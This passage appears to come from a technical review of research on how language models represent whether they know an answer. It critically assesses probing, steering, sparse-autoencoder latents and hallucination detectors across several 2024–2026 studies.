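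Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, ran a comparison that separates the two explanations, although on another task, detecting answers with claims that the retrieved documents don't support. A model that hadn't written the answer read the documents, the question and the answer. The researchers averaged its middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens and trained a logistic regression on these averages. They used 15,090 labelled answers for training and 2,700 for testing, and repeated the experiment with four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters as the reader.

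With the default penalty on large weights, the full-width probe had an AUROC of 0.786 to 0.851. Reducing the hidden states to their first 512 principal components raised this to between 0.879 and 0.894. When Rathmayr and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty on the training data, the full-width probe reached 0.886 to 0.900, slightly better than the 512 components in all four models. The extra dimensions had lowered the AUROC only because the default penalty was too weak, so the gain from removing them doesn't show that they contain only noise.

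The number 512 therefore reflects a convenient way to limit overfitting. The probe doesn't use 512 separate features, because the projection and the regression multiply out to a single direction in the original hidden state. The task also tests knowledge less directly than TruthfulQA does, since a model can check a claim against a document without having stored the fact.

Cho and colleagues don't report tuning the penalty separately for each number of components. Their early peaks show that PLS finds a good classifier in a few steps, which is useful for building a detector, but the other dimensions may also carry the signal.

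### One direction or several

Overfitting can't explain the rise before the peak, because it can't make a classifier better. Going from one component to the best number raised the AUROC by 0.024 to 0.068. The model may represent correctness with several features, each along its own direction. Or PLS may need several components to find one good direction, as in the earlier worked example, where the second component only corrected for variance.

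A method that doesn't depend on the difference of means can distinguish the two possibilities. If correctness needs several features, any single direction should do worse than several together. Cho and colleagues also ran such a method, distributed alignment search (DAS), on five of the models.

| Model | PLS, 1 component | PLS, best | DAS, 1 dimension | DAS, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.751 | 0.762 (5) |
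| GPT-2 Large | 0.750 | 0.791 | 0.784 | 0.784 (1) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.887 | 0.919 | 0.943 | 0.944 (3) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.860 | 0.902 | 0.924 | 0.927 (3) |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.828 | 0.896 | 0.909 | 0.916 (3) |

A single DAS direction beat the first PLS component by 0.033 to 0.081. It also beat the best PLS result in three of the models and came within 0.007 of it in the other two. Allowing DAS more dimensions added at most 0.011. We would expect these results if the later PLS components mostly correct for variance, and they suggest that a second feature would do little to help tell right answers from wrong ones.

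Cho and colleagues instead conclude from the DAS results that the causal effect fits in at most five dimensions, because the peaks lie between 1 and 5. That upper bound is compatible with a single dimension. It also doesn't limit how many dimensions the model itself uses, since the experiment swapped parts of stored hidden states to flip a classifier's prediction. The reported scores are AUROCs, which don't directly measure how often the swaps succeeded.

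The paper's argument against a single direction relies on LDA, which had an AUROC of only 0.549 in GPT-2. Cho and colleagues attribute this to LDA's limit of one direction. But the first PLS component and the full-width logistic regression are also single directions. The PLS component scored 0.719 in the same comparison, and the logistic regression scored 0.80. The more likely problem is the covariance estimate. GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, more than half the number of training answers, and the larger models have more dimensions than answers. Cho and colleagues mention no regularization for LDA.

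Another of their findings favours a single direction. Inside the eight-dimensional PLS subspace, they classified each answer by whether it lay closer to the average right answer or the average wrong one. This rule did about as well as a trained linear classifier in all nine models, and more flexible methods didn't do appreciably better. In Qwen2 7B, a method that gives each class its own covariance raised the AUROC by 0.01 over logistic regression, well within the variation across test portions. Splitting each class into two or three clusters lowered the AUROC. The classes therefore seem to differ mainly in their averages. If two Gaussian classes differ only in their averages, the best possible classifier needs just one direction, as derived earlier.

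Even without PLS, the difference of means in the whole hidden state had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91 after each dimension was rescaled. Eight PLS components added 0.03 to 0.08. Measures that ignore the labels did far worse. The local dimension estimate that Yin and colleagues had used on model-written answers scored 0.51 to 0.58 here, with 20 neighbours instead of 500. Right answers may still be more compact as a class than wrong ones, but that difference hardly helps to classify a single answer.

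A difference of means also needs little data. With 25 labelled answers, it reached an AUROC of 0.69 in GPT-2, which the paper describes as 90% of the AUROC with all the data. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the improvement over guessing was closer to 70% of the improvement with all the data.

### Steering and erasure

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects what a model writes. They trained a probe on 200 TruthfulQA questions, then added its direction to the hidden states of Qwen2 7B at layer 20 of 28 while the model answered the other 617. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest push toward wrong answers, and 52% with the strongest push toward right ones. The difference between the two extremes was 9.1 percentage points. It was 0.8 points for a random direction and 0.3 for a direction perpendicular to the probe's, both with the opposite sign.

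In five other models the change was between 2.8 and 10.0 points. The smallest change, in Gemma 2 2B, is hard to distinguish from chance. With 617 questions, 2.8 points is about one standard error if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The random and perpendicular directions also changed Gemma's error rate by 3.1 and 4.5 points the other way. The paper compares each learned direction with the perpendicular one and gets a difference of 7.3 points for Gemma, but 4.5 of those points come from the perpendicular direction.

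The way the researchers graded the answers is a more general weakness. They counted an answer as right if it shared more words with TruthfulQA's right answers than with its wrong ones. Steering could therefore lower the measured error rate by making the model write in the style of the right answers. In a separate experiment on 300 answers, the same word-overlap measure agreed so poorly with a language model's grading that Cho and colleagues chose not to report an AUROC for freely written answers.

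Erasing one learned direction from the stored hidden states lowered the AUROC in all five models tested, from between 0.77 and 0.94 to between 0.48 and 0.51. As explained earlier, a result like this does not show how many dimensions the subspace has.

Cho and colleagues also tried the method of repeatedly removing a probe's direction and training a new probe. After 32 rounds, the AUROC was still 0.72 to 0.75 in the three larger models. This is better explained by each probe's direction being partly fitted to noise, so that removing it left much of the real difference between the classes in place, than by more than 32 directions carrying the signal, since the PLS sweep gave only two to eight. Cho and colleagues interpret the gradual decline as consistent with a low-dimensional signal, but it doesn't reliably show whether the number of dimensions is small or large.

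### Transfer to other datasets and to the model's own answers

A direction that separates answers in TruthfulQA may not work on other datasets. Cho and colleagues trained a classifier with five PLS components on TruthfulQA alone and tested it on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. Across eight models, the AUROC averaged over these three datasets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. When they trained a new classifier on each dataset, the AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.96, so the hidden states contained a usable signal for those datasets too.

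Training on several datasets and testing on a different one raised the average AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models, which have at least a billion parameters. In the three GPT-2 models, it stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. The GPT-2 models are smaller and not instruction-tuned, so the results don't show which difference matters.

The success of joint training suggests that the datasets share part of a direction. A classifier trained on one dataset would mix this shared part with features that separate right and wrong answers only in that dataset, such as the wording of a particular misconception. Training on several datasets favours features that work in all of them. The transfer results all use five components, so they don't show how many dimensions a classifier needs for the combined data.

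Cho and colleagues left a fifth dataset, HaluEval, out of these averages. A classifier trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, worse than guessing, while classifiers trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98 or higher. The directions for the two datasets were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.08. Even the smallest GPT-2 model reached 0.977 on HaluEval, but only 0.579 on SciQ. A model with so little factual knowledge is unlikely to recognize nearly every false answer, so HaluEval's right and wrong answers probably differ in style or length, and such differences can add a direction unrelated to what a model knows.

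The signal was also much weaker for answers the model chose itself. On CommonsenseQA, where grading needs only the letter of the chosen option, the classifier for Qwen2 7B had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on the model's own. This gap is plausible because a dataset's wrong options include some that the model would never choose, while its own mistakes are options it ranked above the correct one. The gap matters for any claim about known and unknown questions, because a question is unknown exactly when the model would get it wrong by itself.

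### One or two dimensions of truth

The idea of a low-dimensional truth subspace is older than these sweeps. In *Truth Is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found that classifiers trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. They concluded that models represent truth in two dimensions, one for truth in general and one that depends on whether the statement contains a negation.

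Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each fact appeared in four forms, true and false, affirmative and negated. Let $t_A$ be the average hidden state of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and $t_N$ the same difference for negated statements. The two dimensions are then

$$t_G \propto t_A + t_N, \qquad t_P \propto t_A - t_N$$

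where $t_G$ is the general truth direction and $t_P$ the direction for polarity (affirmative or negated). The direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked nearly all of those backwards. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

The angle between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was about 115°. If they have equal length, $t_G$ lies halfway between them, about 57° from each, so moving along $t_G$ goes toward the truth for both affirmative and negated statements. Two dimensions are therefore needed to describe how truth and negation are arranged, but one direction is enough to tell true statements from false ones. A count of dimensions for the same hidden states can give two or one, depending on whether it measures what is needed to describe that arrangement or only to separate true from false.

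Vicidomini then looked for a second dimension among affirmative statements alone. The method takes pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", subtracts one hidden state from the other, and finds the direction in which these differences are largest over all pairs. Adding the second-largest direction barely changed the AUROC, which went from 0.938 to 0.931 with 45 pairs of common facts and from 0.792 to 0.795 with 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset that includes many obscure facts.

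The paper also argues that truth is easier to separate, and closer to one-dimensional, when the model knows the facts. The single direction had an AUROC of 0.795 on CounterFact, "where the model often knows the fact", and 0.656 on TruthfulQA. But Qwen2.5-1.5B completed only 32% of 200 CounterFact prompts correctly, and the paper doesn't report a comparable rate for TruthfulQA. The datasets also differ in style and subject, and TruthfulQA was designed around claims that people often get wrong. A better test would compare the CounterFact facts the model completes correctly with those it doesn't.

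For the claim about dimensionality, Vicidomini relies on the gap between the single direction and a full-width logistic regression.

| Pairs | Single direction | Full-width probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts (45) | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact (250) | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed (250) | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The gap can't measure dimensionality, because the full-width probe also uses a single direction. That direction is fitted to separate true statements from false ones, while the other method finds only the largest differences, which may include much irrelevant variation. In the mixed data, one well-chosen direction still had an AUROC of 0.841.

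The evidence that the gap depends on knowledge is also weak. The difference between the first two rows is 0.011, and the first has only 45 pairs. Vicidomini later tested 14 models on CounterFact and reports that, within each model family, the gap shrinks as the share of prompts completed correctly grows. The two Llama 3.2 models fit this pattern, but the two Granite models and the two Gemma models don't. The Granite model with more correct completions (34% against 26%) had a slightly larger gap. In the Qwen family, the smallest model completed a smaller share of prompts correctly than the next smallest, but its gap was also smaller.

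Across all 14 models, the share of correct completions correlates with the AUROC of the single direction at about 0.4 in the published figures. The correlation is positive, as expected, but with so few models it could easily be due to chance.

Vicidomini also found that the result depends on where the method reads the hidden state. It read the state at the full stop that ended every statement, so the last token was the same for true and false versions. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer word. The average gap over six models then fell from 0.094 to 0.016, which would have made truth look almost perfectly one-dimensional. The AUROC before the first layer rose from 0.500 to 0.534, which must come from the words, because the model hasn't computed anything at that point.

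Cho and colleagues read the last token of the supplied answer, which often differs between right and wrong answers. In their GPT-2 models, the AUROC was already about 0.60 to 0.63 at the earliest layer they report. To test for effects of wording, they added phrases such as "The answer is:" to the start of the answers, and the classifier still reached 0.926 on new questions in Qwen2 7B. But this did not change the rest of the answer, so some of the signal may still come from differences in vocabulary between TruthfulQA's right and wrong answers.

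### Detectors that compress the hidden states

Two detectors use subspaces chosen without looking at which answers are right. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, take theirs from the model's output weights, the matrix $W$ that converts the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token. They factor it as

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top$$

where the columns of $V$ are directions in the hidden state and the diagonal of $\Sigma$ shows how strongly each affects the scores. They call the directions with the strongest effect the semantic subspace and the weakest 5% or so the reasoning subspace. A small neural network reads the part of the hidden state that lies in the reasoning subspace and gives every token a score. The highest score becomes the score for the whole answer.

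The reasoning subspace worked best with 256 dimensions, out of 3,584 in a Qwen model and 4,096 in a Llama model. At that size, Hu and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.840 to 0.929 for detecting wrong answers written by the models. In the four settings where they also tested 256 directions chosen at random from $V$, the random directions scored 0.595 to 0.758, while the reasoning subspace scored 0.840 to 0.894.

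These scores overstate performance on new questions. The models wrote ten answers per question. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) found that the released HARP code divides the answers, rather than the questions, into training and test sets. When they applied that split to questions with at least one right answer, more than 90% of the questions appeared in both sets. They reran HARP with all the answers to each question in the same set.

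| Model and dataset | HARP, published | HARP, questions kept apart | LOTUS, questions kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.840 | 0.677 | 0.793 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.881 | 0.775 | 0.878 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.928 | 0.888 | 0.917 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA | 0.884 | 0.799 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 0.894 | 0.806 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.885 | 0.796 | 0.892 |
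| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.929 | 0.825 | 0.847 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TyDiQA | 0.866 | 0.750 | 0.825 |

The published and rerun figures are also based on different model-generated answers. But on identical answers, the choice of split alone changed HARP's AUROC by 0.04 to 0.13. The comparison with random directions has the same problem, because one set of features may make it easier for the network to recognize questions it was trained on.

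HARP doesn't show that the signal has 256 dimensions. Its directions come from the output weights, so a signal that lies along one line could be a mixture of all 256. The number of directions that works best also depends on how easily the neural network overfits, as it did for the probes of Rathmayr and colleagues. If HARP's advantage over random directions holds up on new questions, it would show that information about correctness is easier to read in directions that barely affect the next token, but not how many dimensions that information occupies.

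LOTUS, the detector that Sharma and colleagues built, uses nine middle layers at once. For each layer and each dimension of the hidden state, it records the largest value over the tokens of an answer, along with high and low percentiles and how these change between layers. Each kind of summary forms a matrix $X$ with one row per layer. A Tucker decomposition, which is a version of PCA for tables with more than two axes, compresses both sides of it:

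$$G = U_L^\top X\, U_F$$

$U_L$ reduces the nine layers to four or five combinations, and $U_F$ reduces the thousands of hidden-state dimensions to 64. The researchers choose both without using the labels, aiming to keep as much of the overall variation as possible. The three summaries together give 896 numbers per answer, which go into a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees.

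LOTUS beat HARP in all eight settings. In the four settings where Sharma and colleagues measured it, LOTUS also separated right from wrong answers to the same question, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.88, so question difficulty can't explain that separation.

Its success doesn't depend much on the particular subspace. Ordinary PCA with the same number of features scored within 0.01 of it in every setting, and a random projection to 896 numbers was only 0.02 to 0.05 worse. If the summaries varied equally in all directions, a random projection this small would have lost most of the difference between right and wrong answers. The result suggests that the hidden states as a whole have a fairly low effective rank. It isn't evidence that correctness has its own small subspace. The number 896 also isn't a count of directions, because the random forest can combine features non-linearly.

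Sharma and colleagues also ran something close to the direct test of compactness that the studies without a trained classifier lacked. They used the largest-value summaries for Qwen2.5-7B on TyDiQA, a set of questions with accompanying passages, and computed one covariance for right answers and another for an equal number of wrong answers. The effective rank was 2.0 to 2.2 times as high for the wrong answers. When they took one right and one wrong answer from each question, so that both classes covered the same questions, the ratio fell to between 1.5 and 1.6.

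Wrong answers vary along more directions than right ones, at least in this model and dataset. This may be because a question usually has few right answers and many possible wrong ones, which should make wrong answers more varied as text. The ratio was largest in the embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the first layer processes them. The extra dimensions may therefore reflect the variety of the text the model wrote. A difference with that source wouldn't exist in hidden states that the model computes before it starts to answer.

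## Evidence from interventions on the activations

A probe can find information that a model never uses. Steering, erasure and swapping test whether models use the difference between known and unknown questions. Most of these experiments compare familiar with unfamiliar entities, or answerable with unanswerable questions, and measure how often the model abstains.

### Latents for familiar and unfamiliar names

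Ferrando and colleagues looked for entity familiarity with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each hidden state $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Training rewards an accurate sum and penalizes the number of nonzero activations $a_j$. Each direction $d_j$, together with its activation, is called a latent, and many latents each respond to one recognizable kind of text.

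The researchers used existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. For each latent $j$ and entity type $t$, they computed the share of known names that activate the latent minus the share of unknown names that do:

$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{known}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}$$

They then took each latent's lowest score across the four entity types and picked the latent for which this was highest. A latent that fires on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7 for players, but if it scored only 0.1 for songs, it would rank below a latent that scored 0.3 for every type. To find a latent for unknown entities, they instead subtracted the known percentage from the unknown one. That latent fires on the invented film "20 Angry Men", while the known-entity latent fires on "12 Angry Men".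 The best latents were in the middle layers.

The researchers also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity latent fired on 53% of them in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama. The known-entity latent fired on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. As expected, the unknown-entity latent fired more often in all three models, but it missed nearly half of the new songs in the Gemma models.

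The latents might respond only to how predictable the words of a name are. Ferrando and colleagues reject this explanation because the latents' activations had correlations of at most 0.07 with the probability of each token in ordinary web text. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on only 0.6% of tokens. Even if those tokens were one standard deviation more predictable than the rest, the correlation would be only about 0.08 (treating the latent as either on or off). The measured correlation was 0.067, so predictability may well explain part of what this latent detects.

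### Steering toward refusal and toward invention

Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat versions of the models by adding a latent's direction to the activations at the last token of the name and at the formatting tokens after the question. In samples of 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time, for all four entity types. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along this direction. The effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama were similar but smaller.

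Getting the models to invent answers was harder. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama. Gemma 2 2B normally declined to give a date of birth for Wilson Brown, the nonexistent player, but with this direction added, it described him as a baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state. If the two are roughly perpendicular, the addition makes up about 80% of the squared length of the result, so the resulting state is very unlike any the model normally produces. The researchers also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. This comparison controls for the general damage that such a large change does, but not for the possibility that the chosen direction promotes refusal for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

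The effect of increasing the steering strength isn't steady either. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At strengths of 200 and 300, it declined to answer. At 500, which is within the range used for the main results, it called him a professional soccer player without answering the question, and by 800 it got his name wrong.

### From familiarity to attention

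Ferrando and colleagues also propose how familiarity could affect the recall of facts. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Gemma 2 2B, early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads extract attributes from that token and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head in layer 18 extracts "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. The later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

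Adding the unknown-entity direction at the name weakened this attention, even for known names, and adding the known-entity direction strengthened it. The researchers compared each effect with those of ten random latents, using 100 prompts. The known-entity latent raised attention significantly more than all ten random latents in both Gemma models and seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-entity latent lowered it significantly more than nine random latents in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the second-best unknown-entity latent lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten. Steering in the Gemma models was at least four times weaker than in the refusal experiment, so extreme hidden states are less of a concern there.

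Weaker attention to the name would explain why a model fails to retrieve a fact, but not why it then declines to answer, since it could make up an answer instead.

### A default refusal in Claude

Researchers at Anthropic found a possible explanation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They decomposed its activations into features similar to the latents above and estimated how much each feature contributed to the first word of a reply. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a record of him. This reply was promoted by a group of "can't answer" features, which seemed to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

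Steering supported parts of this account. Strengthening the known-entity and known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport. Weakening the known-answer features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the unknown-name features in the Jordan prompt didn't make the model decline, and the interventions that worked needed strengths well above the features' normal values. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They studied a handful of prompts and don't claim that the same circuit handles every kind of question.

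One example shows how familiarity with a name can cause a hallucination. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The known-entity features were weakly active on his name, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer, as we would expect if it had recognized the name and attempted an answer without having one.

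An informal study on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, found a similar effect across languages. Steering with Gemma's entity features still worked when the prompt was in Arabic, even though the model then placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The features therefore seem to work whether or not the model's information about the entity is correct.

### A direction for unanswerable questions

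Lavi and colleagues studied questions about a passage that may not contain the answer. For their direction, they chose the difference of means that most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable". They estimated it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT on four datasets: SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. The chosen directions came from layer 16 of 32 in Llama and layers 26 and 27 of 48 in Gemma.

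Used as a detector on its own dataset, the direction had an F1, averaged over answerable and unanswerable questions, of 83.7% in Llama and 82.4% in Gemma. A logistic regression scored higher, at 86.5% and 87.8%. Both methods beat prompts that asked the model to abstain when the passage didn't contain the answer. In a manual check of 100 questions that the direction misclassified, 26 had the wrong label in the dataset.

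On new datasets, the share of unanswerable questions detected fell by an average of 7.4% with the direction and 30.2% with the logistic regression. But this measure ignores false alarms. With the SQuAD direction and its original cut-off, the Llama detector flagged 98% of the unanswerable MuSiQue questions, but also 84% of the answerable ones. Choosing a new cut-off for each dataset raised the average F1 over all combinations from 72.6% to 82.3%. With this adjustment, the direction was significantly more accurate than the logistic regression in 21 of 24 transfers, but the logistic regression was not adjusted. When neither was adjusted, the direction did better in 14 of the 24.

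The directions also transferred to questions without a passage. On SelfAware, which includes philosophical and subjective questions, F1 was between 71% and 79% after adjusting the cut-off. On CREPE, whose questions may contain false premises, F1 was between 59% and 62%.

Steering had a much larger effect than any prompt. At the strongest positive setting, the models abstained on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones. At the strongest negative setting, they abstained on 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. Lavi and colleagues conclude that the direction causally influences the decision to abstain. The results support this conclusion, although the paper reports no comparison with random directions.

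It is less clear that the direction represents whether the passage contains the answer. The researchers selected it for its effect on one output word, which the prompt told the model to use when it couldn't answer. They read it from the formatting tokens just before the reply, where a decision to abstain would be expected. Adding it made the models abstain almost equally often whether or not the passage contained the answer.

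The direction could be part of the decision to abstain even though it classified questions more accurately than the models' own replies did. A model might compute a score for abstaining but set the cut-off too high. Applying a better cut-off to the same score would then classify questions more accurately than the model's replies do.

### State of knowledge or decision to refuse

Experiments that measure only whether a model declines may not distinguish a change in how it represents what it knows from a change in its tendency to refuse. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding or removing one direction controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests, which has little to do with what the models know. A direction estimated from known and unknown questions may overlap with such a refusal mechanism, because models decline unknown questions more often. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization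 Tells* (2026) estimates separate directions for knowing that a mathematics problem has no solution and for saying so.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three reasons for declining to answer: an ambiguous question, a gap in the model's knowledge, and safety. It estimates a direction for each from pairs of prompts that differ only in the element that should make the model abstain. The paper also describes earlier work in which refusal directions for different categories were geometrically distinct but had similar effects when used for steering, with about the same trade-off between more refusals and more wrongly refused requests. The proposed explanation is that the directions share a core of refusal latents but each also has some of its own. If so, a knowledge direction could increase abstention through the shared core, whatever else it represents.

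*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering can suppress abstention as easily as induce it. We would expect the same from a direction that controls only refusal, so steering in both directions doesn't rule out that explanation.

A better test is whether steering affects some questions more than others. Sadeghi and Becker added the difference of means for their "unknown" label to the activations. They then measured the change in abstention separately for wrong answers they classed as uncertain and those they classed as confident. The random direction in the table has the same side effects on neutral text as the difference of means.

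| Change in abstention, in percentage points | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, "unknown" direction | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors, "unknown" direction | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers, "unknown" direction | +7 | +3 | +1 |

The comparison with the random direction makes general damage an unlikely explanation. The effect was also selective, because the models rarely began to decline questions they had answered correctly. But the intervention had little effect on confident errors, which users are least likely to notice.

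This selectivity could mean that the direction represents uncertainty. It could also mean that the models were already close to declining the uncertain questions, so any push toward refusal was enough. The random direction also affected uncertain errors more than confident ones, which fits the second explanation.

Sadeghi and Becker also checked whether steering could correct a model's errors on questions it was able to answer. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these errors in the three models, while a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Each model had at most 41 such errors, so the differences amount to a few answers. Sadeghi and Becker interpret the corrections as small shifts between nearly tied answers, not as retrieval of the fact.

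### Detection without control

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, argue that detecting an unknown entity and acting on it involve different directions. They gave Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000. But adding the difference between the two sets' mean activations made the model refuse less often and invent more. Amplifying up to 50 times a latent that fired on 88% of the invented entities didn't change refusals.

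Galeone and colleagues also built two directions from the output weights, without using hidden states. One favours cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" over "The" and "Paris". They call it a detection direction because it also separates invented from real entities. The other favours words typical of refusals over words typical of compliance. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12 (an angle of about 83°), and it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. They describe this as a small but reproducible alignment between detection and control.

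The words shared by the two lists could produce a cosine of this size. Both lists have "I" on the favoured side and "The" on the opposite side, while "It" is favoured in one and opposed in the other. If the output weights for different words were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Galeone and colleagues also found that the cosine hardly changed with instruction tuning, which they take as evidence that the gap between detection and control arises in pretraining, but the shared words would also explain why the cosine hardly changed.

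The small cosine isn't good evidence of a gap either, as the paper acknowledges, because two directions built by different methods tend to be nearly perpendicular even for behaviours that are easy to steer. The evidence from behaviour is stronger, because the difference of means separated invented from real entities perfectly but moved refusals the wrong way. In Sadeghi and Becker's work, by contrast, the difference of means increased abstention. The results may differ because Sadeghi and Becker compared questions a model could and couldn't answer, most of them about real entities.

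Another of the paper's results is relevant to the selectivity that Sadeghi and Becker found. Adding the direction for cautious words in layers 20 to 25 of 26 reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40% of 100 questions, and the model didn't refuse any of 50 questions about real entities. The researchers built this direction from the output weights for two short lists of words. They chose some of the words because the model often begins its invented answers with them, but they didn't fit the direction to hidden states from known and unknown questions. A direction that mainly promotes cautious wording may therefore be enough to increase refusals only where the model lacks knowledge. In that case, the selectivity would come from the rest of the hidden state.

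### Steering within the natural range

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether Gemma 2 2B uses the two latents that Ferrando and colleagues published. They first reproduced the strong effect of the unknown-entity latent. When they limited its activation to values it takes on real prompts, abstention barely changed. Abstention increased only when they pushed the latent beyond this range.

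Their main experiment swaps values between matched questions. Let $a_K$ and $a_U$ be how often the model normally abstains on questions about known and unknown entities. Let $a_{K \leftarrow U}$ be how often it abstains on the known ones when the latent is set to its normal value on a similar question about an unknown entity. The fraction of the difference that the latent reproduces is then

$$\frac{a_{K \leftarrow U} - a_K}{a_U - a_K}$$

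The fraction is the rise in abstention on known entities divided by the natural difference in abstention between unknown and known entities. Suppose a model abstains on 70% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones. If setting the latent to its unknown-entity value raises abstention on known entities to 16%, the latent has reproduced 6 of the 60 points, and the fraction is 0.1. The matching measure for removal is the fall in abstention on unknown entities when the latent is set to its known-entity value, divided by the same difference.

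Swapping natural values of either published latent transferred only a small fraction of the natural difference. In a test of recall, the model answered more accurately when a question used an entity's common name than when it used a rare alias, but copying the known-entity latent's value from the common name to the alias didn't recover the gain. Che and Li ran the same tests on a separately estimated refusal direction, which did have an effect at natural values, so insensitive tests are unlikely to explain the negative result for the latents.

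An autoencoder may split a signal over many latents, so the results don't show that the model makes no use of familiarity. Che and Li therefore repeated the tests with the difference of means between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the unknown value along this direction had a strong effect, but removing it had a weak one. In Gemma 2 2B, installing it had a weak effect and removing it had a stronger one. Disrupting the model in an earlier layer and then restoring only this direction in a later one recovered little of the behaviour in either model.

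In Gemma, removing one component prevents abstention, but supplying or restoring one doesn't cause it. This is what we would expect if abstention needs several components at once. Redundancy doesn't fully explain the Llama results. It could explain why removal has a weak effect, since other components might carry the same information, but restoring one copy should then have brought back abstention, and it didn't.

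### One latent, one direction or a larger subspace

A latent, a difference of means and a subspace could all describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. Like a difference of means, a latent corresponds to a single direction, but the autoencoder learns that direction to help reconstruct hidden states, without using the labels. In Gemma 2 2B, Che and Li found clear evidence that the model uses the difference of means but no clear evidence that it uses the latents, although all of them separate known from unknown entities. A single latent therefore seems to describe the mechanism incompletely, as the large groups of features in the Claude circuit also suggest. Che and Li also cite a 2026 replication by Vicentino in a Qwen model, where steering with one feature didn't improve calibration but ablating several features increased hallucination.

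The evidence on whether one direction is enough is less direct. Lavi and colleagues combined two directions from different layers and token positions, which raised the average F1 by only 0.6 points, or 0.2 after adjusting the cut-off. But they simply added the two scores, without weighting them or combining them in other ways, and they tested only detection. Research on refusals of harmful requests has moved toward describing refusal with more than one direction. Che and Li cite work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) that describes a cone, meaning a range of directions that all produce refusal.

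None of these experiments measures how many dimensions the model uses to decide whether to abstain. Measuring that would require swapping activations between matched known and unknown questions as the model runs, in subspaces of increasing dimension, until a swap reproduces the natural difference in abstention. Cho and colleagues reported a bound of five dimensions, but it concerns a classifier's judgment of supplied answers, so it can't replace this experiment. The swaps would also need to use naturally occurring activation values. They would need to be compared with the refusal direction as well, because a subspace that contained only that direction could change abstention without representing what the model knows.

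## Tests of what the subspace tracks

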